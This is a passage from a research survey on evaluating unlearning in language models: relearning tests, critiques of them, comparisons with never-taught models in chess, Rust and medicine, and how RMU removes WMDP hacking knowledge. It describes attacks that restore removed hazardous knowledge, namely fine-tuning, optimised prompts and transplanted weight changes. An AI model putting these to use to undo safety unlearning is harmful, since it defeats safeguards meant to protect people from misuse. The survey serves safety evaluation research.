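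The simplest relearning test trains the unlearned model on the forget set and then tests it on the same material. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, does this with TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, and treats the result as a measure of recovered knowledge. Its own method and a rival both do badly. But a model that had never been trained on these authors would also learn something from the forget set, so the result doesn't show how much knowledge had survived unlearning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) runs a similar test and includes a model retrained without the forget set. Models treated with several common methods regained the facts rapidly. The paper's own method slowed relearning but still fell short of retraining.

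Teaching through conversation raises the same problem. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), another language model coaches the unlearned one through several rounds of dialogue. The unlearned model's scores partly recover, and the paper interprets this as the return of suppressed knowledge, but good coaching would also help a model that had never known the material.

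Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids teaching the answers. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, *θ* the original weights and *U* the unlearning process. The process has removed the answer if

I(U(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that instead, a complete removal should leave weights that nobody could tell apart from the actual ones, except for the chance variation that all training involves.

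No one can calculate this quantity for a large model, so they estimate it in four steps:

1. They collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century.
2. They make the model unlearn all of them.
3. They train it again on four fifths of the facts, which come to 628 multiple-choice questions.
4. They test it on the remaining 157.

Training on some of the facts may undo a general tendency to hide them, but it can't reveal the others. If the model answers the remaining questions well, it must have kept those answers. Deeb and Roger summarise the result as

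recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after step 3 ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same training

with both accuracies measured on the facts in step 4.

They applied this to Llama 3 8B with RMU, gradient ascent combined with a retain set, and training on wrong answers. The recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% for every method. Stronger unlearning helped little. Even when they applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, they still recovered most of the event years.

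The recovery rate slightly overstates how much information is recovered because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scores 80%, a model that had lost everything and scored 25% by guessing would still have a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would then mean an accuracy of about 70%, or 83% of the original's advantage over guessing, which is still most of the information.

Deeb and Roger got different results when they used fine-tuning to teach the model random birth years for invented people. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for the other two methods, not far from guessing. They suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are more superficial and so easier to remove, which fits Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning often adds only a thin wrapper. If so, tests on TOFU may overstate how well unlearning works on facts from pretraining.

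The birth years also allowed a control that the other facts did not. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on the test questions after training on the rest, so the training taught it very little about the answers. But the design is sensitive to small flaws. An earlier version of the list contained a few duplicate names, and with that version training recovered the hidden birth years. After Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, training no longer recovered most of that information from models unlearned with the two methods that had low recovery rates.

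A high recovery rate is strong evidence that unlearning only hid the facts, but a low rate is harder to interpret. If unlearning hid each fact in a different place, exposing some might not expose the others. Deeb and Roger tried to construct such a case by training the first half of a network to supply birth years and the second half to suppress selected ones. Accuracy on the suppressed years was 35%, and training on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. They caution that hidden knowledge may behave differently when researchers haven't put it there deliberately.

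Newer methods do somewhat better on this test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares two methods at points where they have nearly the same accuracy before retraining, since a raw gain is hard to interpret when one model starts lower than another. The addition it proposes consistently reduces how much accuracy comes back. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses its own relearning attack on Llama 3.1 8B and finds that the model regains 27 percentage points of accuracy on WMDP when it was unlearned with RMU, and 30 when it was unlearned with a variant of RMU. Some of the other models regain little, but only because unlearning has already wrecked their general behaviour.

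### Training on text that leaves out the answers

Training on related text can also restore unlearned material that the text doesn't contain. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then trained it on passages without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The model began to answer questions with the name "Hermione Granger" again. After light unlearning, this kind of training recovered the missing names and book titles more than 70% of the time, but recovery was harder after heavier unlearning. In another experiment, they trained unlearned models on general biology text based on public articles, with no direct answers to the test questions. The models again gave relevant answers to questions they had answered with nonsense after unlearning.

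Results with unrelated text are less consistent. *Beyond Forgetting* reports that a small number of related examples fully restored the forgotten knowledge, while unrelated examples did not. It also reports that training on biology brought back cyber-security knowledge, which biology text would be unlikely to teach. Yang, Kim and colleagues took models that had been made to forget facts about celebrities and trained them on 1,000 unrelated general instructions. Accuracy on the forgotten facts rose from 0% to between 14% and 33% for six existing unlearning methods on Llama 3.2, and to as much as 64% for gradient ascent on Qwen 2.5.

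Most of those gains are weak evidence. The researchers stopped unlearning when accuracy on the whole forget set reached 33%, the level of random guessing, but measured recovery from 0%. If they tested only the questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly, a model that guessed again would get about a third right. Only the 64% result is clearly above that. Training on a tenth of the forget set and testing on the rest gave stronger evidence, with 68% for gradient ascent and 53% for RMU on Llama 3.2. Judging by the percentages, though, some of the test sets appear to have had only about 20 questions.

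### The case that these tests are inconclusive

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many such tests can't distinguish knowledge a model retained from knowledge it gained during testing. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions made from TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, and tested it on other questions from the same dataset. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about these authors beforehand. Its accuracy on the questions it hadn't been trained on still rose significantly.

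The questions must therefore share patterns that help a model answer without the relevant knowledge. Feng and colleagues call these spurious correlations. They don't identify the patterns, but the correct options in machine-written questions could easily tend to be longer or more specific than the wrong ones. The set also has ten questions for each author, so training on one question might help with another about the same person. Either effect could also raise an unlearned model's score, and an evaluator would mistake the improvement for recovered knowledge.

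They make a similar argument about optimised prompts. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 can carry roughly

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The biology test has about 1,300 four-option questions, and each answer takes 2 bits. Storing the answers to 55% of them would take about

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

The string that Łucki and colleagues used was therefore long enough, in principle, to contain the answers it seemed to recover. To show that this could matter in practice, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model until it had memorised the biology test. They then used seven questions to search for a string that worked well on this model. When they put that string in front of questions to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

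Their other objection concerns answer formats. An evaluator can score a multiple-choice question by checking which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability, by comparing the probabilities of the full answers, or by letting the model write freely. With the optimised string, the RMU model scored 53.9% by letters but only 26.3% when it had to write its answer. Further training also restored accuracy by letters more fully than accuracy by full answers, especially after NPO. Models tended to need fewer examples to relearn when the unlearning data and the retraining data had the same format, so an evaluator who doesn't know how the developer did the unlearning may underestimate what is left.

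Feng and colleagues propose two principles. *Minimal information injection* requires evaluators to add as little new information to the model as possible, through prompts or training. *Downstream task awareness* requires them to test the model in the ways people will use it, including open-ended writing. They recommend that evaluators state a budget for injected information and report results across several formats.

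They also recommend tests of memorisation, such as the *adversarial compression ratio*, which is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If the shortest prompt that produces a 50-token passage is 10 tokens long, the ratio is 5, and the prompt is too short to contain the passage. A high ratio after unlearning is therefore good evidence that the unlearning failed, while a low one is inconclusive.

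These objections are weaker against some of the recovery results than others. The calculation for the optimised string shows how much information it could hold, but the search that produced it used only six of the questions, and it is hard to see how the string could have encoded the answers to more than 1,200 others. The experiment with the small Llama model is also ambiguous. That model had not been through unlearning, but it may have known more biology than its first score showed. If so, the string drew out knowledge the model already had instead of adding it.

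The finding about shared patterns is a more serious problem for Deeb and Roger. They ran their control with a model that lacked the facts only for the birth years, because Llama 3 already knew the pretraining facts that gave the 88% figure. Shared patterns may explain some of that recovery. It seems implausible that they explain all of it, because they would have to raise the accuracy of a model with no relevant knowledge nearly to the original model's, on questions that offer four nearby years as answers.

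Recoveries are most convincing when the test adds almost nothing relevant, as when it deletes weights or trains the model on text that never mentions Hermione Granger. Feng and colleagues cite the recovery to 62.4% as strong evidence of weak unlearning, but they describe the five training examples as coming from the retain set when they came from the forget set. Training on ten examples from the retain set gave a recovery to 61.6%, so the correction hardly affects their point.

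The objection about formats is harder to answer, since most of the headline figures come from multiple-choice tests. But Hu and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues recovered answers that the models had to write out, which is closer to what someone misusing a model would want. The experiments are strong evidence that common unlearning methods hide many facts without removing them, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

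### Why skills are harder to test than facts

Deeb and Roger say that their test doesn't cover the unlearning of capabilities, such as coding. They removed the WMDP questions that depended on a skill, like working out which inputs would make a function return a given value. Those questions followed the same templates and relied on similar facts, so training on some would have helped a model answer the rest.

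Choosing better questions wouldn't solve this problem. The test works for facts because learning the year of one event doesn't help a model work out the year of another. Two Rust problems test the same skill only because what a programmer learns from one helps with the other. If an evaluator found Rust problems with nothing in common, training on some of them would no longer bring out a general ability to write Rust.

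Suppose a model solves no Rust problems after unlearning, then solves 40% of a new set after training on 600 worked programs. Some of that gain is probably recovery and some is new learning. The score doesn't separate the two, because good teaching should also enable a model to solve new problems. Facts are different, because a model that answers questions about events missing from the retraining data must have known about them already.

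Measuring the injection budget in bits doesn't settle the question either. The answers to 628 four-option questions carry at most 1,256 bits. Fifty programs of 200 tokens each could carry about 150,000 bits, but only a small and unknown part of that concerns how to write Rust in general. A one-sentence description of a simple cipher carries far fewer bits and teaches the whole skill.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by using very little training, as in the password-lock experiments, although a capable model might still learn a narrow skill from a few examples. The evaluator could also train on text that contains no code. If the model could write working Rust again after training on general English instructions, the training could not have taught it the skill. A failure would be much weaker evidence that the skill was gone, since unrelated text often fails to restore facts that related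 text restores easily. Training on C++ would be more likely to restore the skill, but it would also teach some ideas that the two languages share.

Researchers could also look for arbitrary details in the retrained model's programs, such as the names of functions in Rust's libraries. These names are a little like birth years, because nobody could reliably work them out from the rules of the language. If the model correctly used library functions that appeared nowhere in the programs it was retrained on, it must have remembered them. But this would still be evidence about facts rather than skill, since a model could remember the names after losing the ability to combine them into a working program.

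Deleting weights or adjusting activations requires no worked examples, so these methods are more promising for skills than their use so far on facts might suggest. Failing to recover a skill this way would still be inconclusive. When an evaluator does train on examples of the skill, the only direct way to estimate how much the examples taught the model is to use the same examples to train another model that never had the skill.

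## Comparison with models that were never taught the skill

If an unlearned model reaches a certain score on new Rust problems after 2 million tokens of training and a never-taught model needs 20 million, something in the unlearned model's weights must have made up for the other 18 million tokens. This inference is stronger the more closely the two models match. A never-taught model that is smaller, has read less text or starts from a lower score may learn Rust more slowly for reasons unrelated to Rust.

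### Same answers, different weights

Lee and colleagues trained two kinds of model from scratch: models that learned a skill and "oracles" that were never taught it. In one experiment, where the skill was Korean, they pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle of the same design on the English alone. In another, they wanted to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, so they gave the oracle extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

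They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's next-token probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical. They did the same with a model that started from random weights. All three models now gave nearly the same answers, but only the bilingual one had ever learned Korean.

Finally, they trained all three on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model regained Korean quickly. The oracle and the model that started from random weights learned it much more slowly, at about the same rate. Since the random-start model had also learned by copying the oracle, the copying can't explain the bilingual model's speed.

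In the arithmetic experiment, the model that had once known multiplication regained it much faster than one that had never been taught it learned it, even though both had trained for the same number of steps. This largely answers the objection that the bilingual model may have been a better learner because it had read twice as much text as the oracle.

### What it costs to start from fresh weights

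A developer who already had an oracle would just release it. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. They unlearned the skill with gradient ascent and a retain set, with RMU, or with a method that pushes the model towards uniform guesses on forget-set text. These methods needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. The researchers then trained a model with random weights to copy the unlearned one on unlabelled text, which is called *distillation*.

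The copies relearned the skill much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher was poor to begin with. It got 62% of the addition and subtraction problems right and still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the teacher that learned to guess uniformly.

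Copying into fresh weights costs a lot of computing power, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, starts the copy from

θ(start) = (1 − α) × θ(unlearned) + α × β × N

where θ stands for the weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). The copy then learns from the unlearned model's outputs, usually until it has regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set. They score the result by

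robustness = (P(UNDO) − P(unlearned)) ÷ (P(filtered) − P(unlearned))

where P is performance on the forget task after relearning, and "filtered" refers to a model retrained without the skill's data. A score of 0 means that the extra work gained nothing, and 1 means that the copy resists relearning as well as the filtered model.

For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with α, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55 to help much. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's resistance with 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining.

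UNDO worked less well on a model that Lee and colleagues had not built themselves. When they applied it to Gemma-2-2B with the WMDP questions on biology and cyber-security, it slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair, because the distillation used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original pretraining.

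*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal essay by a member of the team, is more pessimistic than the paper. It argues that a network's weights support many behaviours at once, so removing one capability means rebuilding much of the structure, and its writer doubts that any method will do this with little compute. The essay also argues that serious damage to the weights is necessary for robust removal but doesn't guarantee it. Developers could also confine a risky skill to chosen parameters during pretraining and delete those parameters later, but they must know in advance what they will want to remove.

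The experiments are consistent with this view but don't establish it. They covered a few methods, mostly on very small models. The essay's author also admits to having no formal argument that further training must always recover the old skill by the easy route.

### Holding general ability constant

A model that has trained longer on anything tends to learn new things faster. Two models with the same design can therefore learn at different speeds, so Marosi and Antal, in their preprint, compare models that predict everything except the skill equally well.

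Their main example is chess, with games written as sequences of moves. A player whose king is under attack (in check) must respond to the attack, and this happens on about 7% of boards. Marosi and Antal gave their models complete games to read but left the replies to check out of the loss. The models saw these replies as part of the game, but training never rewarded them for predicting one. The measure of the skill is

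competence = legal probability ÷ (legal probability + unsafe probability)

where the two terms are the probability that the model gives to legal replies and to moves that leave the king under attack.

They measured general ability by *background loss*, the prediction error on all the moves they did not withhold, where lower is better. A model trained on only 10% of the replies to check needed a background loss 0.40 lower to reach a competence of 0.70. Withholding an equal share of randomly chosen moves caused no delay, so the delay came from the missing replies, not from less training overall.

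One never-taught model, with 64 million parameters, put 48% of its probability on moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 2% for a fully taught model. But when Marosi and Antal looked only at the legal replies, its top choice matched the human's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully taught model and 30% for chance. The model seems to have learned which replies were good without learning that it had to get out of check.

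These models had still read the withheld replies. To rule out learning from those replies, Marosi and Antal trained other models only on games in which no check ever occurs. The new models ranked the human's reply first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for fully taught models. They had therefore learned much of the skill from other positions, even though every example of it had been removed.

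Once the training loss included the replies again, the never-taught models learned the rest quickly. From the best checkpoint of each training run, they needed at most 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that a new model of the same size needed from scratch. The share rises to 3.1–7.5% counting the preparatory steps that restarted the training procedure. Fast relearning alone is therefore poor evidence that an unlearned model had kept its skill.

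### A scrambled rule as a control

A model might learn the replies quickly because it already knows a good deal about chess, or because it has become good at learning any pattern in this format. Marosi and Antal separated these explanations with a scrambled version of the rule. They fixed a permutation of the move labels and applied it to every reply to check. If the permutation turned "king to e2" into "pawn to h4", for instance, every correct reply of "king to e2" would become "pawn to h4". The scrambled rule was as predictable as the real one, and the numbers of tokens that models starting from scratch needed to learn the two rules were within a factor of 1.06 of each other.

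Models that already played chess well but had never been taught the skill needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as to learn the real one. A general ability to learn quickly would have helped with both rules, so most of the difference must come from knowledge that fits real chess.

The same control worked on facts in a larger model. Marosi and Antal withheld the capitals of countries from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on web text. The model needed 12 times as many tokens to learn wrong capitals, given in a fixed order, as to learn the real ones. For a model trained from scratch, the ratio was 1.3.

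They ran this control only on never-taught models. Anyone who uses it on an unlearned model has to allow for the preference that a never-taught model also shows for the real rule. Suppose an evaluator invents a scrambled Rust by consistently swapping keywords and library names, and the two models need the following amounts of training to reach the same score.

| Training needed (hypothetical) | Real Rust | Scrambled Rust | Scrambled ÷ real |
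|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 1 million tokens | 40 million tokens | 40 |
| Never-taught model | 5 million tokens | 40 million tokens | 8 |

The two models learn the scrambled language equally quickly, so they seem to be equally good learners. The never-taught model's ratio of 8 reflects what it had learned about real Rust from other text. The unlearned model's ratio of 40 is five times higher, which suggests leftover skill. If the unlearned model had needed only 8 million tokens for scrambled Rust, its ratio would also be 8, and the evaluator could attribute its speed on real Rust to quick learning.

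### Chess models that had once known the rule

Marosi and Antal also directly compared models that were never taught to answer check with models that had learned to and then lost the skill. They made 13 comparisons, with models of 9.7 million to 163 million parameters, and removed the skill in four ways. Two were forms of neglect, in which they continued training without the replies for either 8 million or 64 million tokens. The other two were gradient ascent and a method like RMU.

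The models that had lost the skill sometimes started with a higher score than the never-taught models. To correct for this, Marosi and Antal counted a never-taught model's tokens only after it reached the other model's starting score. The never-taught models still needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to finish learning the skill.

An even stronger result came from training whose loss included no replies to check. Within 12 steps, the models unlearned by gradient ascent rose to a competence of 0.81–0.91, above the 0.659 that roughly matches the level at which Marosi and Antal count the skill as acquired. The never-taught models' competence changed by less than 0.03 under the same training, so it can hardly have taught the unlearned models to answer check. The unlearned models recovered a skill, and not just a set of facts, without relevant examples.

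But that test can miss a surviving skill. Marosi and Antal also worked with molecules written as strings of characters, where the skill was to close a ring of atoms with the correct digit. After unlearning with the RMU-like method, these models stayed at a competence of 0.01 to 0.09 through 240 further steps without the withheld digits, which an evaluator might have taken for removal. When the digits returned, never-taught models needed 3.7 to 6.5 times as many tokens to learn the skill as these models needed to recover it. Across all the removal methods, the ratio ranged from about 4 to 11, with a wide margin of error because the models that had once had the skill needed only one to three steps.

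The advantage nearly disappeared for English grammar. In 300-million-parameter models, never-taught models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens as unlearned models to learn to match verbs such as "is" and "are" to their subjects. Unlearning also removed less of this skill. The better version of gradient ascent reduced competence to 0.61–0.70, while never-taught models were at 0.50–0.51, the level of guessing. Five unlearned models met the target before any relearning. The comparison is much less informative for a skill like this, because a never-taught model also learns it with few tokens, about 2% of the number that the original training took.

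### Rust at 7 billion parameters

Marosi and Antal's experiment with Rust tested a skill closer to the kind developers might want to remove. At the same background loss, their 7-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data predicted Rust-specific terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for the model trained on unfiltered data.

They then continued training the filtered model on the unfiltered mixture of web text and code. The model closed half of the accuracy gap after 9.4 million tokens, 2.1% of the 450 million that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level. Only 0.22% of the mixture was Rust, so the model had seen roughly 21,000 tokens of Rust by then, about as much as a hundred short programs.

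The ability to write programs took much longer to recover. Marosi and Antal gave the models 212 Rust tasks, sampled ten answers to each and checked whether the code compiled. The table shows the filtered model's progress, with the amount of Rust calculated from Rust's share of the mixture.

| Tokens of mixed text | Of which Rust, roughly | Answers that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18% |
| 16 million | 35,000 | 20% |
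| 63 million | 140,000 | 17% |
| 126 million | 280,000 | 20% |
| 252 million | 560,000 | 29% |
| 500 million | 1.1 million | 37% |

The share of the unfiltered model's programs that compiled fell from 45% to 41% after the same 500 million tokens of further training, which equal 13% of the filtered model's original training. By then, the difference between the two models' compile rates was within the margin of error. The share of programs that also passed their tests rose from 3.8% to 6.3% in the filtered model, compared with 7.6% in the unfiltered one.

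After 40 million tokens, the filtered model had closed three quarters of the gap on Rust terms, but the share of its programs that compiled had not improved. An evaluator who tested only vocabulary would have concluded that most of the Rust ability had returned. The compilation results also support the assumption that fifty examples are too few to teach a language, since even 280,000 tokens of Rust made little difference to the programs. But those tokens were scattered through much other text, and training on Rust alone might teach the language with fewer.

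The figure of 2.1% needs a correction as well. The 3% of the Rust text that the filter left in place came to about 259,000 tokens, as much as 117 million tokens of the unfiltered mixture would contain. Adding those to the total gives

(9.4 million + 117 million) ÷ 450 million ≈ 28%

The small remainder can have a large effect. Chess models that had kept 3% of the replies to check needed a quarter as much training afterwards as models that had kept none. Marosi and Antal also trained smaller models, of 20 million to 300 million parameters, with no recognised Rust documents. These closed half of their gap with 4.7–6.6% of the Rust tokens needed when training from scratch, which is probably a fairer estimate of the training needed than 2.1% or 28%.

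The experiment included only one filtered 7-billion-parameter model and no unlearned one, so it can't show whether unlearning leaves knowledge of Rust in a model. It does provide a baseline for models of this size. If an unlearned one regained half of its lost Rust vocabulary from a hundred programs, that would be almost no evidence that the knowledge had remained, because the filtered model, which had been taught almost no Rust, did the same.

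### Filtering medicine and weapons-related knowledge

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made this comparison using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used a classifier to find medical text in the pretraining data. Document filtering removes whole pages that are mainly medical, while token filtering removes only the medical words and phrases.

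They tried two kinds of token filtering. With *masking*, the model reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them, as in Marosi and Antal's chess models. With *removal*, a placeholder replaces the words, so the model never reads them either.

Before any fine-tuning, the largest model filtered by removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

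Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. They also applied RMU to an unfiltered model and fine-tuned it in the same way. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the masked model 3 times as many, and the model trained with removal 13 times as many. The RMU model started out much worse at medical text than any of the filtered models, but its error fell almost immediately, so a bad score after unlearning was again a poor guide to how much of the skill remained.

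The difference between 3 and 13 suggests that a model learns something useful from having text about a subject in its input, even when it is never trained to predict that text. It also shows that "never-taught" can be a loose term. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned basic French from fragments of French in English documents. Their classifier detects medical knowledge, and they acknowledge that some text may strengthen a capability without looking medical.

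A model trained on filtered data can learn to decline questions about the missing subject instead of answering with nonsense. After refusal training, the model trained with removal declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it rarely declined ordinary requests. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on larger models (6.9 billion parameters) and on knowledge related to weapons. Rathi and Radford report that the filtered models were about ten times as resistant to harmful fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. According to Marosi and Antal, the filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. They could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, which safeguards added after pretraining could prevent.

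The next table lists the main comparisons. The chess, molecule and grammar results come from Marosi and Antal, the medical results from Rathi and Radford, and the last row from O'Brien and colleagues.

| Skill or subject | Parameters | Extra training needed by the never-taught model |
|---|---|---|
| Answering check in chess | 9.7 to 163 million | 5–20 times |
| Closing rings in molecules | 9.7 and 24 million | 4–11 times |
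| English subject–verb agreement | 300 million | 0.8–2.7 times |
| Medical text | 1.8 billion | 1.5 times (documents), 3 times (masking), 13 times (removal) |
| Weapons-related knowledge | 6.9 billion | About 10 times |

In these studies, a never-taught model usually takes longer to acquire a skill than an unlearned one takes to regain it. The size of the gap depends on the skill, the removal method and how thoroughly the developer filtered the data, so the studies don't support a single ratio. Only the chess, molecule and grammar comparisons carefully hold general ability fixed. The medical experiment also measures how well a model predicts text, which is different from how well it could treat a patient.

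O'Brien and colleagues' result seems to conflict with how quickly Rust ability returned. Marosi and Antal point out that 300 million tokens were only 0.055% of the pretraining of O'Brien's models, whereas their own filtered model trained on up to 13% of its original amount. That may explain some of the difference. But 500 million tokens of Marosi and Antal's mixture contained only about a million tokens of Rust, so if most of the 300 million tokens concerned weapons, O'Brien's models resisted far more relevant text. Rust may be easier to learn for a model already trained on a lot of other code, and the leftover 3% would have helped too.

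### Why the cost keeps falling

Rathi and Radford found that filtering hurt larger models more, relative to unfiltered models of the same size, but that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover. Marosi and Antal report that this share was below 0.2%. So a filter can remove nearly all the benefit of a model's pretraining on a subject, and a relatively small amount of further training can still restore it.

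Marosi and Antal's equation for the chess models helps to explain how both can be true. If a model keeps a fraction *f* of the training on a skill, its log odds of getting a given position right change by

ln[(*f* + τ) ÷ (1 + τ)]

Here τ is how much the rest of the text helps, relative to the skill's own examples. For a model trained without any of those examples, *f* is 0, and its odds are τ ÷ (1 + τ) times those of a fully taught model. In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.15 early in training to about 0.015 later, so the never-taught model's odds fell from about 13% to about 1.5% of the fully taught model's. The never-taught model was still improving, but the fully taught model was improving faster.

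The cost of teaching the missing skill fell over the same period. Marosi and Antal predict this cost from how good a *normally taught* model with the same size and background loss would be. If the target is a competence of 0.6 and the normal model would reach 0.8, its log odds exceed the target by about 1. They call this excess a surplus. A line fitted to 312 training runs in chess, molecules and web text gives

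cost ≈ 10^(−0.53 − 0.97 × surplus)

as a share of the tokens needed from scratch. Individual runs typically differ from the line by a factor of about 2. The table applies it to a skill that would take a billion tokens to learn from scratch.

| Competence of a normally taught model | Surplus | Cost for a never-taught model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | About 300 million tokens |
| 0.80 | 1 | About 32 million tokens |
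| 0.92 | 2 | About 3.4 million tokens |

None of these three models has been trained on the skill. If a developer defined incapacity as failure after 10 million tokens of training, the third would count as incapable and the first two probably would not. In all three domains, the training needed fell as the surplus grew, and at a given surplus larger models needed less. The decline was slower for the molecules, where each unit of surplus cut the training needed about fourfold rather than tenfold.

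The models' scores before training barely predicted this. Marosi and Antal took pairs of models from the same domain, among 207 runs that started near the lowest possible score, and tried to predict which model in each pair would need less training to learn the skill. Starting scores gave the correct order 53% of the time, barely better than chance, while surplus gave it 85% of the time. Two models that both score zero on Rust can therefore need very different amounts of training before they write a working program.

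A claim of incapacity therefore needs to specify a date as well as a training budget. A released model's weights stay the same, but a developer who applies the same filter to next year's better model can't assume that undoing its effect will take as much training. Someone could also train the released model further on harmless text, which would probably reduce the training needed to add the missing skill, although the further training takes compute too. The claim that a model learns Rust no faster than a never-taught model is still meaningful as a claim about removal, but this kind of removal gives potential victims less protection as never-taught models get better at learning.

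The comparison also becomes harder when the never-taught model learns quickly. The best 64-million-parameter chess model that was never taught the skill learned it in about two training steps. An unlearned model can't be measurably faster than that, so an evaluator would have to use smaller steps, fewer examples or a harder target to see a difference.

One person's training can also save others from having to repeat it. In the chess models, Marosi and Antal isolated the weight change that came from the returned replies and added it to later checkpoints of the same training run. A change of 1.5% in the size of the weights gave those checkpoints the skill with no further training, although an equivalent change did nothing for a model that had started from different random weights. Everyone has the same copy of an open-weight model, so one person could do the training and publish the result.

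A developer who can't afford to train a never-taught version of a very large model could train small ones and extrapolate. Marosi and Antal tried this with the withheld capitals, using models of up to 431 million parameters to predict how much training would be needed at 7 billion. The predictions were fairly close, with measured amounts between 0.28 and 1.45 times the predicted ones. A developer who relied on such a prediction could still overestimate the training needed to restore a skill by a factor of three or four.

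## Attempts to remove coding and hacking skills

Researchers usually test whether a model has lost the ability to hack by asking it multiple-choice questions about hacking. One of the more demanding experiments on coding measured how well a model predicts existing Python code. Both tests are easy to run and repeat, but a model can do badly on either and still be able to break into a computer or write a working program.

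### The cyber-security questions in WMDP

The hacking questions come from the same benchmark as the biology questions in the relearning tests. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions with four options each, including 2,225 on cyber-security. Later papers use a somewhat smaller version.

The cyber questions follow the stages of an attack: gathering information about a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, launching the exploit, and keeping control of the machine without being noticed. About two thirds of the questions (1,455) concern the second stage, including 410 on reading assembly code, 380 on working out what a function does, and 300 on taking apart network packets. Li and colleagues concentrated on this stage because it is often the hardest. Writing an exploit for a well-defended target can take years, but once someone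 has packaged it, much less skilled people can use it. Questions about the later stages mostly deal with well-known tools, such as Metasploit.

The test therefore involves some skill as well as facts. A model has to follow a procedure to work out what an unfamiliar function returns, which is why Deeb and Roger removed such questions from their test of factual unlearning. But every question only requires the model to pick one of four letters.

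### How RMU works

RMU came out with the benchmark. It doesn't train a model to give any particular answer about hacking. Instead, it disturbs the model's activations on text about hacking, so that later layers receive something they can't use. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a layer of the network and a random vector *r*.
2. Run the model on a passage about hacking and measure how far its activations at that layer are from *r*.
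3. Run the model and a frozen copy of the original on ordinary text, and measure how far apart their activations are.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce both distances, then repeat with new passages.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, write the loss as

loss = ‖h(forget) − r‖² + α × ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

where h stands for the activations of the model in training, h₀ for those of the original, and α for the weight on ordinary text. When they ran RMU on a model with 26 layers, they changed weights in only three of the early ones. The other 23 layers kept whatever they had contributed to answering questions about hacking, although they now received unusual input.

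Li and colleagues describe a close relative of RMU called CUT (contrastive unlearn tuning). CUT replaces RMU's random vector with the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice at penetration testing" and for the same sentence with "expert" instead of "novice". It then pushes activations on hacking text in the novice direction. Zephyr-7B's score on the cyber questions fell from 42.9% to 24.9%, almost exactly what guessing would give. Its score on MMLU, the general academic test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

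The forget set for these experiments was a poor sample of hacking. Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for terms such as "firmware extraction", then used another language model to select passages with detailed instructions for attacks. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, found that many of the published texts were copies of project description pages, with at most three sentences of useful content among the site's menus and buttons. They had to turn the material into questions and answers before they could use it.

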